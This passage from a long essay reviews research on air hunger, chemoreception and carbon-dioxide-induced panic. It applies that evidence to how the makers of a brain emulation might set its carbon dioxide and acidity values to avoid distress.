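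Air hunger seems to arise only when people get less air than their brainstems command, although a strict mismatch model implies that too much air should also be uncomfortable. The paralysed volunteers in the 1990 experiment felt little or no air hunger at 35 mmHg, even though the ventilator was probably giving them more air than their brainstems commanded. Bloch-Salisbury and colleagues also found that ventilation gave equal relief whether the person or someone else controlled it, so people do not have to control a breath for it to help.

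The mismatch model is appealing mainly because it allows expectation to affect breathlessness. Lagravinese and colleagues note that patients with similar lung impairment can report very different levels of breathlessness, and that this might reflect what their brains expect. They call the evidence for this indirect, and the subtraction model could explain the same variation if people differ in how strongly they respond to drive. The subtraction model fits the physiology somewhat better, but nobody has tested a person with low drive and no lung signals, so an emulation's makers should not assume that low drive will be comfortable.

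Under either model, a single breath is too short a period for judging air hunger. Evans and colleagues abruptly changed the tidal volume of six mechanically ventilated volunteers while keeping their blood gases constant. The stretch receptors respond fully on the first breath, but the volunteers' air hunger changed more slowly, which *Air hunger* attributes to processing in the brain. Anyone comparing an emulation's drive with its lung signals would therefore need to average both over time. Air hunger researchers commonly average carbon dioxide over about a minute for the same reason.

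### From signal to distress

The cats in the two 1992 experiments had no working cortex, so those recordings cannot show how the signal becomes a feeling. In people who are short of breath, brain scans most consistently show activity in the insula, a region of cortex folded deep inside each side of the brain that also responds to pain, thirst and hunger. *Air hunger* counts 16 imaging studies of uncomfortable breathing, all of which found activity there. But only three produced air hunger, while the other 13 made people breathe against a resistance, which mainly produces a sense of effort.

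In one air hunger study, Evans and colleagues scanned six volunteers on a ventilator and reduced their tidal volume from about 1.4 litres to 0.75 litres while holding carbon dioxide constant. The reduction also activated the amygdala, which is associated with fear. Lower in the brain, *Neuroimaging of cerebral activations and deactivations associated with hypercapnia* (2001) found activity in the pons and midbrain of nine young adults who had inhaled carbon dioxide. The active areas included the parabrachial nucleus and the periaqueductal grey, which lie in the brainstem between the breathing centres and the forebrain.

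Müller and colleagues pooled 13 imaging studies and looked for places where the reported activity overlapped. Across all the studies, it overlapped on both sides of the brain in the insula and the cingulate cortex, which helps to turn feelings into motivation, but not in the amygdala. Among only the studies that restrained breathing, which come closest to air hunger, it still overlapped in the cingulate cortex but not in the insula. Breathing against a load instead activated a touch-processing area, part of the temporal lobe and the right thalamus.

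They interpret this as evidence that the emotional side of breathlessness and its intensity have separate pathways. That conclusion seems too strong for such small groups of studies, in which a region can drop out because its reported location varies slightly from study to study. The results also don't identify any single region whose activity an emulation's makers could treat as a measure of air hunger.

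The imaging evidence is all correlational, so an active region might be producing the distress, responding to it or preparing an action. The effects of damage to a region are better evidence of its role. *Blunted perception of breathlessness in three cases of low grade insular-glioma* (Chapman, Farrell and colleagues, 2024) reports on three people with slow-growing tumours in the insula. The researchers limited each patient's ventilation to its resting level and raised carbon dioxide in steps. Before surgery, the patients' air hunger increased by an average of 2.8 percent of the rating scale for each extra mmHg of carbon dioxide, compared with 11 percent in ten healthy people.

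Air hunger began at a carbon dioxide level of about 41 mmHg in the two patients who felt any and 43 mmHg in the healthy group, a difference that was not significant. Chapman and colleagues suggest that the thalamus or brainstem controls whether the signal gets through, while the insula affects how strongly a person feels it. This is plausible, but the evidence is limited because only two patients could be compared.

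The third patient reported no air hunger before surgery, but had noticed that something was wrong with the breathing and said "it did not bother me at all". This suggests that a person can detect a breathing problem without being distressed by it. The tumour had also spread into the amygdala, so the insula may not explain the whole effect. The amygdala does not provide a simple explanation either, since people with damage to it on both sides can still panic when they inhale carbon dioxide.

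Surgery had a different effect on each patient. One patient's sensitivity roughly doubled and returned to the normal range. Another's fell from 4.3 to 0.9 percent per mmHg, and that patient's existing breathlessness disappeared. The third, who had felt no air hunger before surgery, could no longer tolerate the restricted breathing and stopped before the experimenters added any carbon dioxide. Chapman and colleagues attribute the differences to surviving tissue and to compensation by the healthy side of the brain. They conclude that a working insula is essential for registering the unpleasantness of breathlessness. But two of the patients still felt some air hunger before surgery, and all three had an unaffected insula on the other side.

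An earlier study of four people with strokes in the insula also found reduced breathlessness, but critics disputed the result because the patients were more breathless than the comparison group before the test. The patients with tumours had no air hunger at normal carbon dioxide, which avoids that problem, but their average age was 41, compared with 25 in the healthy group.

Electrodes inside the brain show the order of events more precisely than scans do. *Insular routing to orbitofrontal cortex enables breathing awareness*, a 2025 preprint, describes recordings from neurosurgical patients during brief disruptions to their breathing. An early response in the front of the insula predicted whether a patient would notice the disruption. Activity followed in the orbitofrontal cortex, which the researchers associate with appraisal, and the premotor cortex, which they associate with compensation.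 This evidence is still correlational, because the researchers recorded the insula's activity but did not block it.

The insula also responds to ordinary breathing. *Human forebrain neural synchronization and entrainment to breathing* (2026) reports that brain rhythms across much of the forebrain synchronise with breathing during wakefulness, sleep and mechanical ventilation. Activity in an emulation's insula could therefore reflect comfortable breathing, detection of a disruption, or distress. Interpreting it would also require measurements of the brainstem's drive and the lung signals and, if the emulation can answer, its own report.

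## Setting the carbon dioxide signal

The makers of an emulation can probably control its air hunger most directly by setting the carbon dioxide level that its chemoreceptors sense. They may need to set more than one number, because the brain detects carbon dioxide largely through acidity, several kinds of cell take part, and the carotid bodies add a separate, faster signal.

### From carbon dioxide to a command to breathe

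Carbon dioxide passes easily from the blood into the brain, where it combines with water to form carbonic acid. The acid releases hydrogen ions, which lower the pH. In arterial blood the relationship is:

pH = 6.1 + log₁₀(bicarbonate ÷ (0.03 × carbon dioxide))

With typical values of 24 millimoles per litre for bicarbonate and 40 mmHg for carbon dioxide, blood pH is 7.40. If carbon dioxide rises to 50 mmHg and bicarbonate stays the same, the pH falls to 7.30. The fluid around brain cells has its own bicarbonate level, which can change over hours or days. Anyone who sets carbon dioxide in a detailed brainstem model therefore has to choose a bicarbonate value too.

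The best-understood central chemoreceptors are in the retrotrapezoid nucleus, a small cluster of neurons near the front surface of the lower brainstem. Mice have about 700 of them (Gonye, Shi and colleagues, 2024, *Intrinsic Molecular Proton Sensitivity Underlies GPR4 Effects on Retrotrapezoid Nucleus Neuronal Activation*). When acidity rises, these neurons fire faster and excite the circuits that generate the breathing rhythm, so breathing becomes faster and deeper.

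Neurons in the retrotrapezoid nucleus have two known acid sensors, the receptor GPR4 and the potassium channel TASK-2. Hydrogen ions activate GPR4 and close TASK-2, and closing TASK-2 makes the neuron easier to excite. Mice lacking one of these sensors have a weaker breathing response to carbon dioxide, and mice lacking both have almost none. In mice lacking GPR4, returning it to the retrotrapezoid nucleus alone fully restores the response.

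Some researchers think retrotrapezoid neurons mainly relay signals from other cells. On that view, GPR4 and TASK-2 only keep the neurons excitable, so removing these proteins would weaken the response to carbon dioxide even if neither one sensed acid. Gonye and colleagues tested this by altering a single amino acid in GPR4, which left the receptor in place but reduced its sensitivity to acid. The mice responded much less to carbon dioxide but normally to low oxygen. In slices of their brainstems, some retrotrapezoid neurons no longer responded to acid, although their general excitability had not changed.

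This is strong evidence that GPR4 is a sensor, but it leaves part of the response unexplained. Removing TASK-2 from mice with the altered receptor did not reduce the breathing response further, which is hard to reconcile with the near-total loss of the response in mice that lack both molecules. The altered mice also had about the same resting carbon dioxide level as their normal littermates, so the sensitivity of the sensors and the resting level are partly separate settings.

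### The role of astrocytes

Astrocytes are brain cells that support neurons and exchange chemical signals with them. *Role of Astrocytes in Central Respiratory Control* (Okada, Fukushi and colleagues, 2026) describes experiments in which acid raised calcium inside astrocytes near the retrotrapezoid nucleus. The astrocytes then released ATP, which cells use as both a fuel and a signal, and the ATP excited neighbouring neurons and stimulated breathing. Activating the astrocytes with light also stimulated breathing. Astrocytes from the cortex did not release more ATP-containing packets in response to acid, so the response seems to be a specialised property of brainstem astrocytes.

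Researchers are less certain how the astrocytes detect the change. Carbon dioxide can block a potassium channel called Kir4.1/Kir5.1, which makes the cell release ATP. It also seems to open connexin26, a channel that may respond to carbon dioxide itself rather than to acid. A third candidate, a sodium-bicarbonate transporter, is in doubt because recent evidence suggests the breathing response does not need it.

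Astrocytes might also affect how much carbon dioxide reaches the sensors. In most of the brain, extra carbon dioxide widens the blood vessels, and the increased flow carries some of the gas away. In the retrotrapezoid nucleus, extra carbon dioxide narrows the vessels, so the gas builds up and stimulates breathing more.

Okada and colleagues consider astrocytes an integral part of the system, but acknowledge that the relative contributions of astrocytes and neurons are still debated. They have a stake in the debate, because their group proposed an early model in which glia-like cells were the primary sensors. There is good evidence that astrocytes contribute, but the claim that they are the main sensors is much less secure.

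An emulation that included only neurons might therefore respond too weakly to a normal carbon dioxide value. One that included astrocytes might respond wrongly if its makers set the pH but left out carbon dioxide. The makers could avoid some of these errors by setting the firing rate of the retrotrapezoid neurons directly, but they would need to know the normal rate in a living person. They would also have to consider other sensitive areas. Eugenín and Richerson (2024), in *Alternative and expanding views on central respiratory chemoreception in health and disease*, note that early researchers found three acid-sensitive regions on the surface of the lower brainstem alone.

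### What the carotid bodies add

The makers would need more than carbon dioxide and oxygen values to work out the firing rate to supply for the carotid nerve fibres. Dempsey and Welch report that the carotid bodies also respond to potassium, temperature, the concentration of the blood, noradrenaline and insulin.

The carotid bodies respond to carbon dioxide within seconds, whereas the central response takes minutes. After surgeons remove or disconnect both carotid bodies, people lose the fast response to carbon dioxide and the increase in breathing caused by low oxygen, according to *Evaluating the Importance of the Carotid Chemoreceptors in Controlling Breathing during Exercise*. Their breathing still matches their metabolism at rest and during moderate exercise.

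Removing the carotid bodies also seems to make breath-holding easier. *The Influence of Age on Interaction between Breath-Holding Test* cites a study by Davidson and colleagues of people whose carotid bodies had been removed to treat asthma. They ended their breath-holds at higher carbon dioxide levels than healthy volunteers did. They still took a breath eventually, so the carotid bodies cannot be the only source of the urge to breathe.

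Sources disagree about how much they contribute. An article in Physiology News argues that they have little or no role in determining when a breath-hold ends. *Prior oxygenation, but not chemoreflex responsiveness, determines breath‐hold duration during voluntary apnea* found no significant correlation between breath-hold time and the strength of people's chemoreceptor responses. *The Influence of Age*, by contrast, found that people who responded more strongly to a single breath of carbon dioxide held their breath for much less time. Since breath-hold time also depends on motivation and lung volume, none of these results shows how much air hunger would remain if the carotid nerves sent no signals.

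Silencing the carotid bodies could also disturb the breathing rhythm. In *Respiratory rhythm irregularity after carotid body denervation in rats*, rats breathed about a quarter more slowly than normal five weeks after losing both carotid bodies, and sometimes stopped breathing briefly. By ten weeks, their breathing rate no longer differed significantly from that of rats given sham surgery.

The paralysed volunteers breathed oxygen-rich gas, so an emulation with normal carotid signals might have a stronger drive to breathe than they did at the same carbon dioxide value.

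### Breathing rhythm from an isolated brainstem

Isolated brainstem tissue can keep producing a breathing rhythm. Okada and colleagues describe brainstem slices from newborn mice in which the rhythm-generating neurons keep firing in regular bursts. In other experiments, researchers preserve more of the brainstem and record bursts in the phrenic nerve, which normally makes the diaphragm contract.

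Isolated tissue also responds to acid. Retrotrapezoid neurons fired faster when Gonye and colleagues made the fluid around their slices more acidic. The rhythm and the acid response came from different preparations, but an emulation would contain both circuits and the connections between them, so it could generate a strong drive to breathe with no lungs attached.

Physiologists who keep brainstem tissue alive in a dish already have to choose a carbon dioxide level. Gonye and colleagues bubbled the fluid around their slices with gas containing 5 percent carbon dioxide, which at sea level gives a partial pressure of about 38 mmHg, close to the normal arterial level.

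The slices are an imperfect model of an emulated adult. Okada and colleagues point out that slices from newborn animals lack mature connections, signals from the body, and normal temperature and oxygen levels. The slices also have no forebrain, so they provide evidence only about drive, not distress.

### People born without a response to carbon dioxide

Congenital central hypoventilation syndrome, a rare condition caused by mutations in the gene PHOX2B, is a natural test of what happens when carbon dioxide does not increase the drive to breathe. Mice with such a mutation lack the retrotrapezoid neurons that normally express the gene, and die soon after birth because they stop breathing. Dempsey and Welch note that the carotid bodies, their nerve fibres and the part of the brainstem that receives those fibres also express PHOX2B, so the mutation could affect several parts of the pathway.

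People with the condition breathe too little in deep sleep and need a ventilator. Many breathe adequately while awake, and *Life without ventilatory chemosensitivity* (Shea, 1997) attributes this to signals related to arousal, thinking and movement. Removing the response to carbon dioxide therefore does not remove all drive to breathe.

*Respiratory sensations in subjects who lack a ventilatory response to CO2* (Shea, Andres and colleagues, 1993) studied five patients aged 8 to 17 whose breathing did not increase with carbon dioxide. The patients reported no respiratory discomfort when they inhaled the gas or when they held their breath for as long as they could, and they held it much longer than healthy children of the same age. When three of the patients exercised heavily, their breathing increased nearly as much as that of the healthy children, and all three felt something like shortness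 of breath.

Shea and colleagues offer two explanations. One is that air hunger comes from chemoreceptor signals that reach the forebrain without passing through the breathing centres, while breathlessness during exercise comes from the limbs or the brain's commands to move. The other is that both sensations come from corollary discharge. On this second explanation, the patients felt nothing from carbon dioxide because it did not increase their drive to breathe, but they felt breathless during exercise because exercise did increase it.

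Later studies slightly favour corollary discharge but do not settle the question. Harper, Macey and colleagues (2005) note in *Hypercapnic exposure in congenital central hypoventilation syndrome reveals CNS respiratory control mechanisms* that high carbon dioxide wakes these patients, which suggests that some chemoreceptor signals still reach the brain. If so, those signals are not enough to cause air hunger. But *Ventilatory responses to exercise in humans lacking ventilatory chemosensitivity* found that patients did not breathe harder when lactic acid would have built up in their blood, which suggests that their carotid bodies were ineffective.

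*Respiratory sensations during heavy exercise in subjects without respiratory chemosensitivity* (Spengler, 1998) compared four patients with six healthy people during exhausting cycling. The patients felt less breathless, though they also breathed somewhat less. Direct chemoreceptor signals might therefore add to breathlessness in healthy people.

The breath-holds are also some evidence that low drive is comfortable without lung movement. These patients felt no discomfort, even though their lungs weren't moving and their carbon dioxide was rising. That fits the subtraction model better than the mismatch model, although their lungs still held air and could have sent a steady stretch signal.

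*Dyspnea in young subjects with congenital central hypoventilation syndrome* (Bokov, Dudoignon and colleagues, 2025) complicates the claim that people with the condition feel no breathlessness. It reviewed tests in which 30 young patients breathed oxygen with rising carbon dioxide, and 20 of them had symptoms. Median peak carbon dioxide was 67 mmHg in those 20 and 72 mmHg in the ten without symptoms, who tended to be older. The strength of the patients' remaining breathing response did not explain who had symptoms.

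Some of these symptoms may not have been air hunger, since carbon dioxide at such levels has many effects on the body. The median peak was also far above the levels that healthy, paralysed volunteers described as severe. Still, the results make it unsafe to assume that an emulation with no breathing response to carbon dioxide could tolerate having the signal set to any value.

The condition also varies more than its usual description suggests. *The homozygous long variant of 5-HTT gene in congenital central hypoventilation syndrome* (Couque, Dudoignon and colleagues, 2026) summarises earlier measurements in young patients. A quarter had almost no central response to carbon dioxide, half had a reduced response and a quarter had a relatively preserved one. In *Higher baseline heart rate variability in CCHS patients with progestin-associated recovery*, two of five patients regained a response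 while taking synthetic hormones. Some circuits may therefore be inactive rather than missing.

### Choosing a value for an emulation

The makers could hold the carbon dioxide value in the normal range, hold it low, let a simulated lung set it, or delete the chemoreceptors.

**Holding it in the normal range** keeps the chemoreceptors close to the original brain's conditions. The range should be what was normal for that person. One volunteer in *Air hunger* had a mean resting level of 42.5 mmHg, and the researchers measured the stimulus as an increase above it. Couque and colleagues found that five children with one variant of a serotonin gene had a median resting level of 49 mmHg, while 18 other children with the condition had a median of 42 mmHg, even though the two groups were about equally sensitive to carbon dioxide. The groups were small, but the result is another reason to treat resting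 level and sensitivity as separate settings. The makers should measure both before the scan if they can, and allow for people's adaptation to a raised level.

The margin for error is small, since the paralysed volunteers in the 1990 experiment reported severe air hunger at only 44 mmHg. If the emulated chemoreceptors were slightly too sensitive, a normal value could produce a strong drive to breathe, which the emulation could not reduce if the value were held constant. This error would show up as commands to the phrenic nerve that stayed stronger than the original person's resting commands.

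**Holding the carbon dioxide signal low** should reduce the drive to breathe. An emulation could have a low value without breathing more, which a person cannot easily do. Lowering arterial carbon dioxide from 40 to 20 mmHg requires twice as much alveolar ventilation, by Dempsey and Welch's figures, and this also increases the relief from lung inflation. *Air hunger* notes that researchers could study low ventilation together with low carbon dioxide in a steady state only by extraordinary means, such as removing the gas from the blood outside the body. This combination, which looks safest for an emulation without lungs, is therefore largely untested in people.

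Low carbon dioxide may also stop the breathing rhythm during sleep. In a living person, the gas then builds up until breathing restarts, but a fixed value would never rise, so the pause could last until the emulation woke. This need not be harmful when no tissue needs oxygen, but it would leave long gaps in the phrenic commands, which the makers could mistake for a fault in the scan. A low value also does not guarantee that the emulation will be calm. Couque and colleagues note that people with hyperventilation syndrome, who have persistently low carbon dioxide, are often anxious, though the anxiety may cause the low carbon dioxide rather than result from it.

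**Deleting the chemoreceptors** has the most direct support from people with the congenital condition, but their brains, unlike an emulated adult's, developed without a normal response to carbon dioxide. They also have problems with emotion and with controlling blood pressure, temperature and glucose, according to *Impaired neural structure and function contributing to autonomic symptoms*. Their lack of discomfort may therefore not come only from missing chemoreceptors.

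Waking breathing might also take up some of their attention. *fMRI studies evaluating central respiratory control in humans* describes one patient whose brainstem and frontal cortex were more strongly connected when breathing without assistance. A ventilator brought the patient's brain activity closer to normal and improved their planning and self-control. A single case is weak evidence, but it suggests that thinking may suffer when automatic control of breathing is missing.

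Sudden deletion might not lower the drive much. Dempsey and Welch describe an experiment that silenced the carbon dioxide-sensitive retrotrapezoid neurons in awake rodents. The animals breathed faster and retained carbon dioxide, but their total ventilation did not fall significantly. Other cells and arousal can evidently sustain breathing, at least for a while. If an emulation kept producing strong breathing commands after deletion, or produced them only while awake, its drive would be coming from these other sources.

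Deleting the chemoreceptors also has limited benefit when the carbon dioxide value is fixed. They then have no changes to respond to, so deletion removes only their baseline firing. The makers could instead reduce that firing gradually by lowering the value, and could reverse the change if it went badly.

**Letting a simulated lung set the value** restores the feedback loop. It is the only one of the four choices that could correct on its own for slightly oversensitive chemoreceptors. The basic calculation is simple, since the equation that links carbon dioxide to alveolar ventilation needs only one other input, the rate of carbon dioxide production. For an emulation with no metabolism, designers must also choose this rate, and doubling it without increasing ventilation would double the carbon dioxide level.

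The main danger is that the loop can suffocate the emulation. If the simulated breaths stopped while carbon dioxide production continued, the carbon dioxide level would rise as it does in a patient whose ventilator fails. Timing errors are also a risk, because a living brain receives fast signals from the carotid bodies and slow ones from the central chemoreceptors. If the body simulation ran slower than the brain, it would deliver the correction too late. Breathing commands that repeatedly grew and faded, followed by swings in carbon dioxide, would be a sign of this delay.

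A simulated lung with a ceiling on carbon dioxide seems the best compromise. The carbon dioxide level could fall when the emulation breathed more but could never rise above the person's own resting level, even if the lung program crashed. The ceiling would not prevent air hunger caused by other sources of the drive to breathe or by missing lung signals. If the makers could not supply lung signals, a low fixed carbon dioxide level would probably be safer than a normal one, although the evidence for that is indirect.

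The makers could check their chosen value by lowering it a few mmHg without telling the emulation, waiting several minutes and asking about its breathing. If the phrenic commands weakened and the discomfort eased, the original value was probably too high. If the commands weakened but the discomfort stayed the same, the makers would need to look for a cause other than carbon dioxide, starting with the signals from the lungs.

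## Preventing panic triggered by carbon dioxide

A carbon dioxide value that suits the breathing centres might prevent air hunger but still leave an emulation prone to panic. Inhaled carbon dioxide can cause both, and parts of the brain outside the breathing centres also sense the gas or the acid it forms. Preventing air hunger would also prevent panic if panic is only a reaction to it, but if the brain has a separate suffocation alarm, the makers have to deal with that as well. The human evidence suggests that panic and air hunger are partly separate, although much of it comes from a handful of unusual patients.

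### The carbon dioxide challenge test

Psychiatrists can provoke panic in the laboratory by asking people to inhale carbon dioxide. *Carbon Dioxide Inhalation*, a 2026 review, describes two common versions of the test. People either take a single deep breath of gas containing 35 percent carbon dioxide or breathe 7 to 7.5 percent for several minutes.

These are large doses. At sea level, the 35 percent mixture has a carbon dioxide pressure of about 250 mmHg once the airways have moistened it. A single breath mixes with the air already in the lungs, so the pressure in arterial blood stays well below 250 mmHg, but it rises very fast. The 7.5 percent mixture has a carbon dioxide pressure of about 53 mmHg, and if someone keeps breathing it, their arterial pressure will settle above that level. Paralysed volunteers reported severe air hunger at lower levels, but they could not breathe harder in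 response, as people taking a challenge test can.

Griez, Colasanti and colleagues (2007), in *Carbon Dioxide Inhalation Induces Dose-Dependent and Age-Related Negative Affectivity*, gave 64 healthy people two breaths of each of four gas mixtures, containing 0, 9, 17.5 and 35 percent carbon dioxide, in random order and without telling them which was which. Higher concentrations produced stronger feelings that matched the psychiatric definition of panic. Older people reacted less. Individuals vary widely, and *Understanding rat emotional responses to CO2* reports that only half of the healthy participants in a test with this range of doses felt more fear and anxiety.

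According to *Carbon Dioxide Inhalation*, healthy people rarely have a full panic attack during a carbon dioxide challenge, whereas most people with panic disorder do. One explanation is that the patients' carbon dioxide sensors, or the circuits that process their signals, are too sensitive. Another is that patients are more frightened by a pounding heart and breathlessness, and the fear makes these sensations worse.

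### Klein's false suffocation alarm

In *False Suffocation Alarms, Spontaneous Panics, and Related Conditions*, the psychiatrist Donald Klein (1993) favoured the first explanation. He proposed that the brain has a suffocation monitor, which triggers breathlessness, panic and an urge to flee when usable air seems to be running out. In panic disorder, he argued, the monitor is too sensitive and triggers these responses even when there is plenty of air. Carbon dioxide is an important cue because our ancestors would rarely have breathed much of it except when trapped with their own exhaled air.

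Klein argued that this alarm differs from ordinary fear. Breathlessness is a leading symptom of panic attacks, but only 28 percent of the frightened soldiers in a 1950 study reported it during combat. Unlike physical emergencies, panic caused by carbon dioxide does not seem to raise the stress hormone cortisol. When people with panic disorder inhaled 5 percent carbon dioxide, all of them breathed harder, but only those who went on to panic complained of breathlessness.

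The proposed monitor also responds to lactate, which the brain produces when it is short of oxygen. Lactate infusions cause panic in many patients, but exercise raises lactate in the blood without causing panic, so Klein suggested that the monitor also responds to how hard the muscles are working. On this theory, an emulation with a high lactate value and no simulated exertion would have the combination that indicates suffocation. Surroundings may matter too. When 70 people put on masks and full protective gear, three panicked at once and 11 others became markedly anxious within ten minutes.

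In a later version of the theory, the brain's own opioids keep the alarm from going off too easily. Kyriakoulis and Freire (2025) report in *Fear Circuits in Panic Disorder* that healthy volunteers had feelings much like a panic attack when given lactate together with naloxone, a drug that blocks opioids. If this version is right, how easily an emulation's alarm goes off would depend partly on its simulated opioids.

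Klein's theory has done poorly in several direct tests. It predicts that breathing symptoms best distinguish the attacks of people with panic disorder from the occasional attacks of other people. Vickers and McNally (2005), in *Respiratory symptoms and panic in the National Comorbidity Survey*, found that neither smothering nor breathlessness strongly distinguished the groups among 609 people with a history of panic. *Biological Challenge Manipulation* compared a breath of 35 percent carbon dioxide with hyperventilation, which lowers carbon dioxide. People with an oversensitive monitor should find the carbon dioxide much worse, but none of the study's ways of classifying participants predicted a difference in their emotional reactions. *The Implications of the Diving Response in Reducing Panic Symptoms* found that anxious patients could hold their breath about as long as other people, though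 the study was small.

Roth, Wilhelm and Pettit (2005), in *Are Current Theories of Panic Falsifiable?*, make the more basic objection that the theory has no biological measure that unambiguously indicates breathlessness. The makers of an emulation would face the same difficulty. Roth and colleagues also consider the rival theory that hyperventilation causes panic already refuted, and the rival theory that catastrophic thoughts cause it the hardest to test.

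The dispute affects what the makers would need to correct. They could compensate for an oversensitive monitor by lowering the carbon dioxide value or adjusting the sensors. But if the original person was frightened by bodily sensations, an irregular beat in the simulated heart might set off a panic attack even with normal blood gases.

### Children who cannot sense carbon dioxide

Klein described congenital central hypoventilation syndrome, in which carbon dioxide hardly increases the drive to breathe, as the converse of panic disorder. If that is right, children with the syndrome should be less anxious than others. *Anxiety and congenital central hypoventilation syndrome* used interviews with parents to compare 13 children who had the syndrome with 292 children from the community. The children with the syndrome had significantly fewer anxiety symptoms than every comparison group, even though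 they were living with a potentially fatal illness. Two of the 13 (15 percent) had an anxiety disorder, compared with 24 percent of the community group and 47 percent of the 15 children in that group who had asthma.

The difference in symptoms is more informative than the difference in diagnoses, because at the community rate about three of the 13 children would have had a disorder, only one more than actually did. Parents may also miss anxiety that a child would report. The condition does not eliminate fear, since *It Takes a Village* describes a patient with a specific phobia. Still, the study is some evidence that a brain that has never responded normally to carbon dioxide is calmer as a result.

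### Panic without an amygdala

The amygdala was the obvious candidate for a separate alarm because a 2009 study in mice had found that it detects carbon dioxide directly and triggers fear. Feinstein and colleagues (2013) therefore gave the challenge test to three women with extensive damage to the amygdala on both sides. The University of Iowa's *New study contends different areas of brain responsible for external versus internal* (2013) describes one of them, known as SM, who had not felt terror since adolescence. Snakes, horror films and being held up at knifepoint had not frightened her.

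All three women with brain damage panicked after one breath of 35 percent carbon dioxide. They gasped, their hearts raced and they tried to tear off their masks. They said the feeling was completely new to them. Three of the 12 healthy participants panicked. If the brain damage made no difference, there was about a 4 percent chance that all three patients would be among the six people who panicked. The patients' higher rate could therefore be a coincidence, but there is no sign that the damage protected them.

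As the breath approached, many healthy participants sweated and their hearts beat faster, while the patients showed no fear. This suggests that the amygdala helps people anticipate a threat from outside but is not essential for panic that starts inside the body. Feinstein and colleagues, quoted by Bownds (2013), note that many brain areas outside the amygdala have sensors for carbon dioxide and acidity.

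Khalsa, Feinstein and colleagues (2016), in *Panic Anxiety in Humans with Bilateral Amygdala Lesions*, retested two of the women, identical twins, by injecting isoproterenol instead of giving them carbon dioxide. Isoproterenol is similar to adrenaline, acts mainly outside the brain, and causes palpitations and breathlessness. One twin panicked and rated her breathlessness 10 out of 10. The other felt anxious and scared but reported no breathlessness or choking. Neither twin reacted to an injection of salt water.

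The second twin is the best evidence that preventing air hunger would not prevent all anxiety. She became anxious without feeling breathless or having any extra carbon dioxide, perhaps because she could feel her heart pounding. However, only the twin who felt breathless had a full panic attack, so breathlessness may still help turn anxiety into panic.

These cases do not show which part of the brain produced the panic. The damage was mostly in the basolateral amygdala, and Khalsa and colleagues think that some of the central amygdala probably survived. *The integrated brain network that controls respiration* links that region to fear caused by carbon dioxide. The twins' brains may also have reorganised after the damage. A little supporting evidence comes from people without brain damage. *Defensive eye-blink startle responses in a human experimental model of anxiety* concludes that carbon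 dioxide can cause anxiety without the stronger startle reflex that the amygdala normally helps to produce.

### Acid sensors outside the breathing centres

*Acid–base dysregulation and chemosensory mechanisms in panic disorder* reports that researchers think the acidity caused by inhaled carbon dioxide triggers panic. Several brain regions could detect this acidity.

*Estrogens, age, and, neonatal stress* estimates that neurons in the basolateral amygdala are about ten times less sensitive to carbon dioxide and acid than those in the retrotrapezoid nucleus, although it says that direct comparison is impossible. If the estimate is roughly right, a small error in an emulation's carbon dioxide value would increase its drive to breathe even if the error were too small to affect the amygdala.

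The hypothalamus, which helps regulate the body's internal state, contains another chemoreceptor area. Neurons there release orexin, a chemical that promotes wakefulness and strengthens breathing reflexes. *Disruption of estradiol regulation of orexin neurons* notes that people with panic disorder have more orexin in the fluid around the brain, and that rats need active orexin neurons to become prone to panic. Khalsa and colleagues also name the bed nucleus of the stria terminalis, a small region next to the amygdala. It was intact in both twins, and animal studies link it to anxiety caused by carbon dioxide.

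The periaqueductal grey, in the midbrain, seems to produce the panic response, whether or not it senses acid itself. *Evidence That the Periaqueductal Gray Matter Mediates the Facilitation of Panic-Like Reactions* reports that electrically stimulating the upper half of this region in people causes panic, breathlessness and a "hunger for air". An emulation could therefore suffer panic and air hunger from a fault in this region, even if every carbon dioxide value were correct.

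### What the mouse studies add

Two mouse studies from 2026 looked at cells other than neurons. One, *Sex differences in responses to panicogen CO2 inhalation* (Lam, Munisetti and colleagues), studied TDAG8, an acid sensor on microglia, the brain's immune cells. Microglia with this sensor are common in the subfornical organ, a small brain region that monitors the blood, has a leaky blood-brain barrier and connects to fear circuits.

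Female mice froze more than males while breathing 5 percent carbon dioxide, and their breathing increased more. Deleting TDAG8 in females reduced the increase in breathing but not the freezing. In earlier work on males, the deletion reduced the freezing but did not change the breathing response. The groups were small, with only five mice of each type in the TDAG8 breathing test. But in both sexes the deletion changed only one of the two responses, which is hard to explain if a single alarm controls both.

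*Midbrain PAG Astrocytes Modulate Mouse Defensive and Panic‐Like Behaviors* (Barcelon, Noh and colleagues, 2026) is a study of astrocytes in the periaqueductal grey. Calcium rose in these cells when mice smelled fox odour or fled from a hand or a remote-controlled car, but not when they met a female mouse or a new object. Destroying many of the astrocytes made mice freeze less in response to fox odour. Activating them with light made mice freeze with no threat present, apparently because the astrocytes released ATP.

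None of these threats involved carbon dioxide, so the experiments do not show that the astrocytes sense acid. But they suggest that an emulation containing only neurons could have an abnormal panic response, and that overactive simulated astrocytes might trigger panic.

Freezing and jumping are reasonable evidence that a mouse has detected a threat, but weak evidence about what it feels. *Understanding rat emotional responses to CO2* points out that people who inhale 20 to 35 percent carbon dioxide describe feeling paralysed or wanting to flee, which resembles how rodents behave. Lam and colleagues add that common drugs for panic disorder reduce mice's reactions to the gas. However, mice also freeze at fox odour and at sounds they associate with electric shocks, so freezing is not specific to suffocation, and mice cannot report whether they feel short of air.

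Mouse results can be misleading about the human amygdala. John Wemmie, the senior author of the 2013 study, had worked on the earlier mouse experiment and expected the human patients not to panic, but they did. Mouse studies are useful for finding circuits that an emulation should include, but its makers should not use them to decide which circuits are safe to remove.

### Which values the makers would need to set

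The makers should supply acidity and carbon dioxide values to every region that senses them, even if they control the breathing centres in some other way. Fixing the firing rate of the retrotrapezoid neurons, for example, would leave the sensors in the forebrain with whatever value the software happened to use. The main sites are these:

| Site | Why it matters | What to supply |
|---|---|---|
| Basolateral amygdala | Senses carbon dioxide, probably much less sensitively than the brainstem | Normal acidity of the surrounding brain fluid |
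| Bed nucleus of the stria terminalis | Linked to anxiety from carbon dioxide in animals, and intact in the twins | Normal acidity of the surrounding brain fluid |
| Hypothalamus | Contains chemoreceptors and orexin neurons | Normal acidity, and the person's usual orexin activity |
| Subfornical organ | Monitors the blood, and has microglia that sense acid | Blood acidity that agrees with the carbon dioxide value |
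| Periaqueductal grey | Can produce panic and air hunger when stimulated | Normal resting activity in neurons and astrocytes; no one has shown that it needs its own acid signal |

Default values are particularly dangerous. A programmer might start the simulation at pH 7.0 because that is neutral for water, but blood with a normal bicarbonate level reaches pH 7.0 only when carbon dioxide is about 100 mmHg. A sudden change might also be worse than a steady error, since the strongest challenge test works by raising carbon dioxide very quickly. It would be sensible to set all the sites to matching values before the emulation wakes, and to make any later changes slowly.

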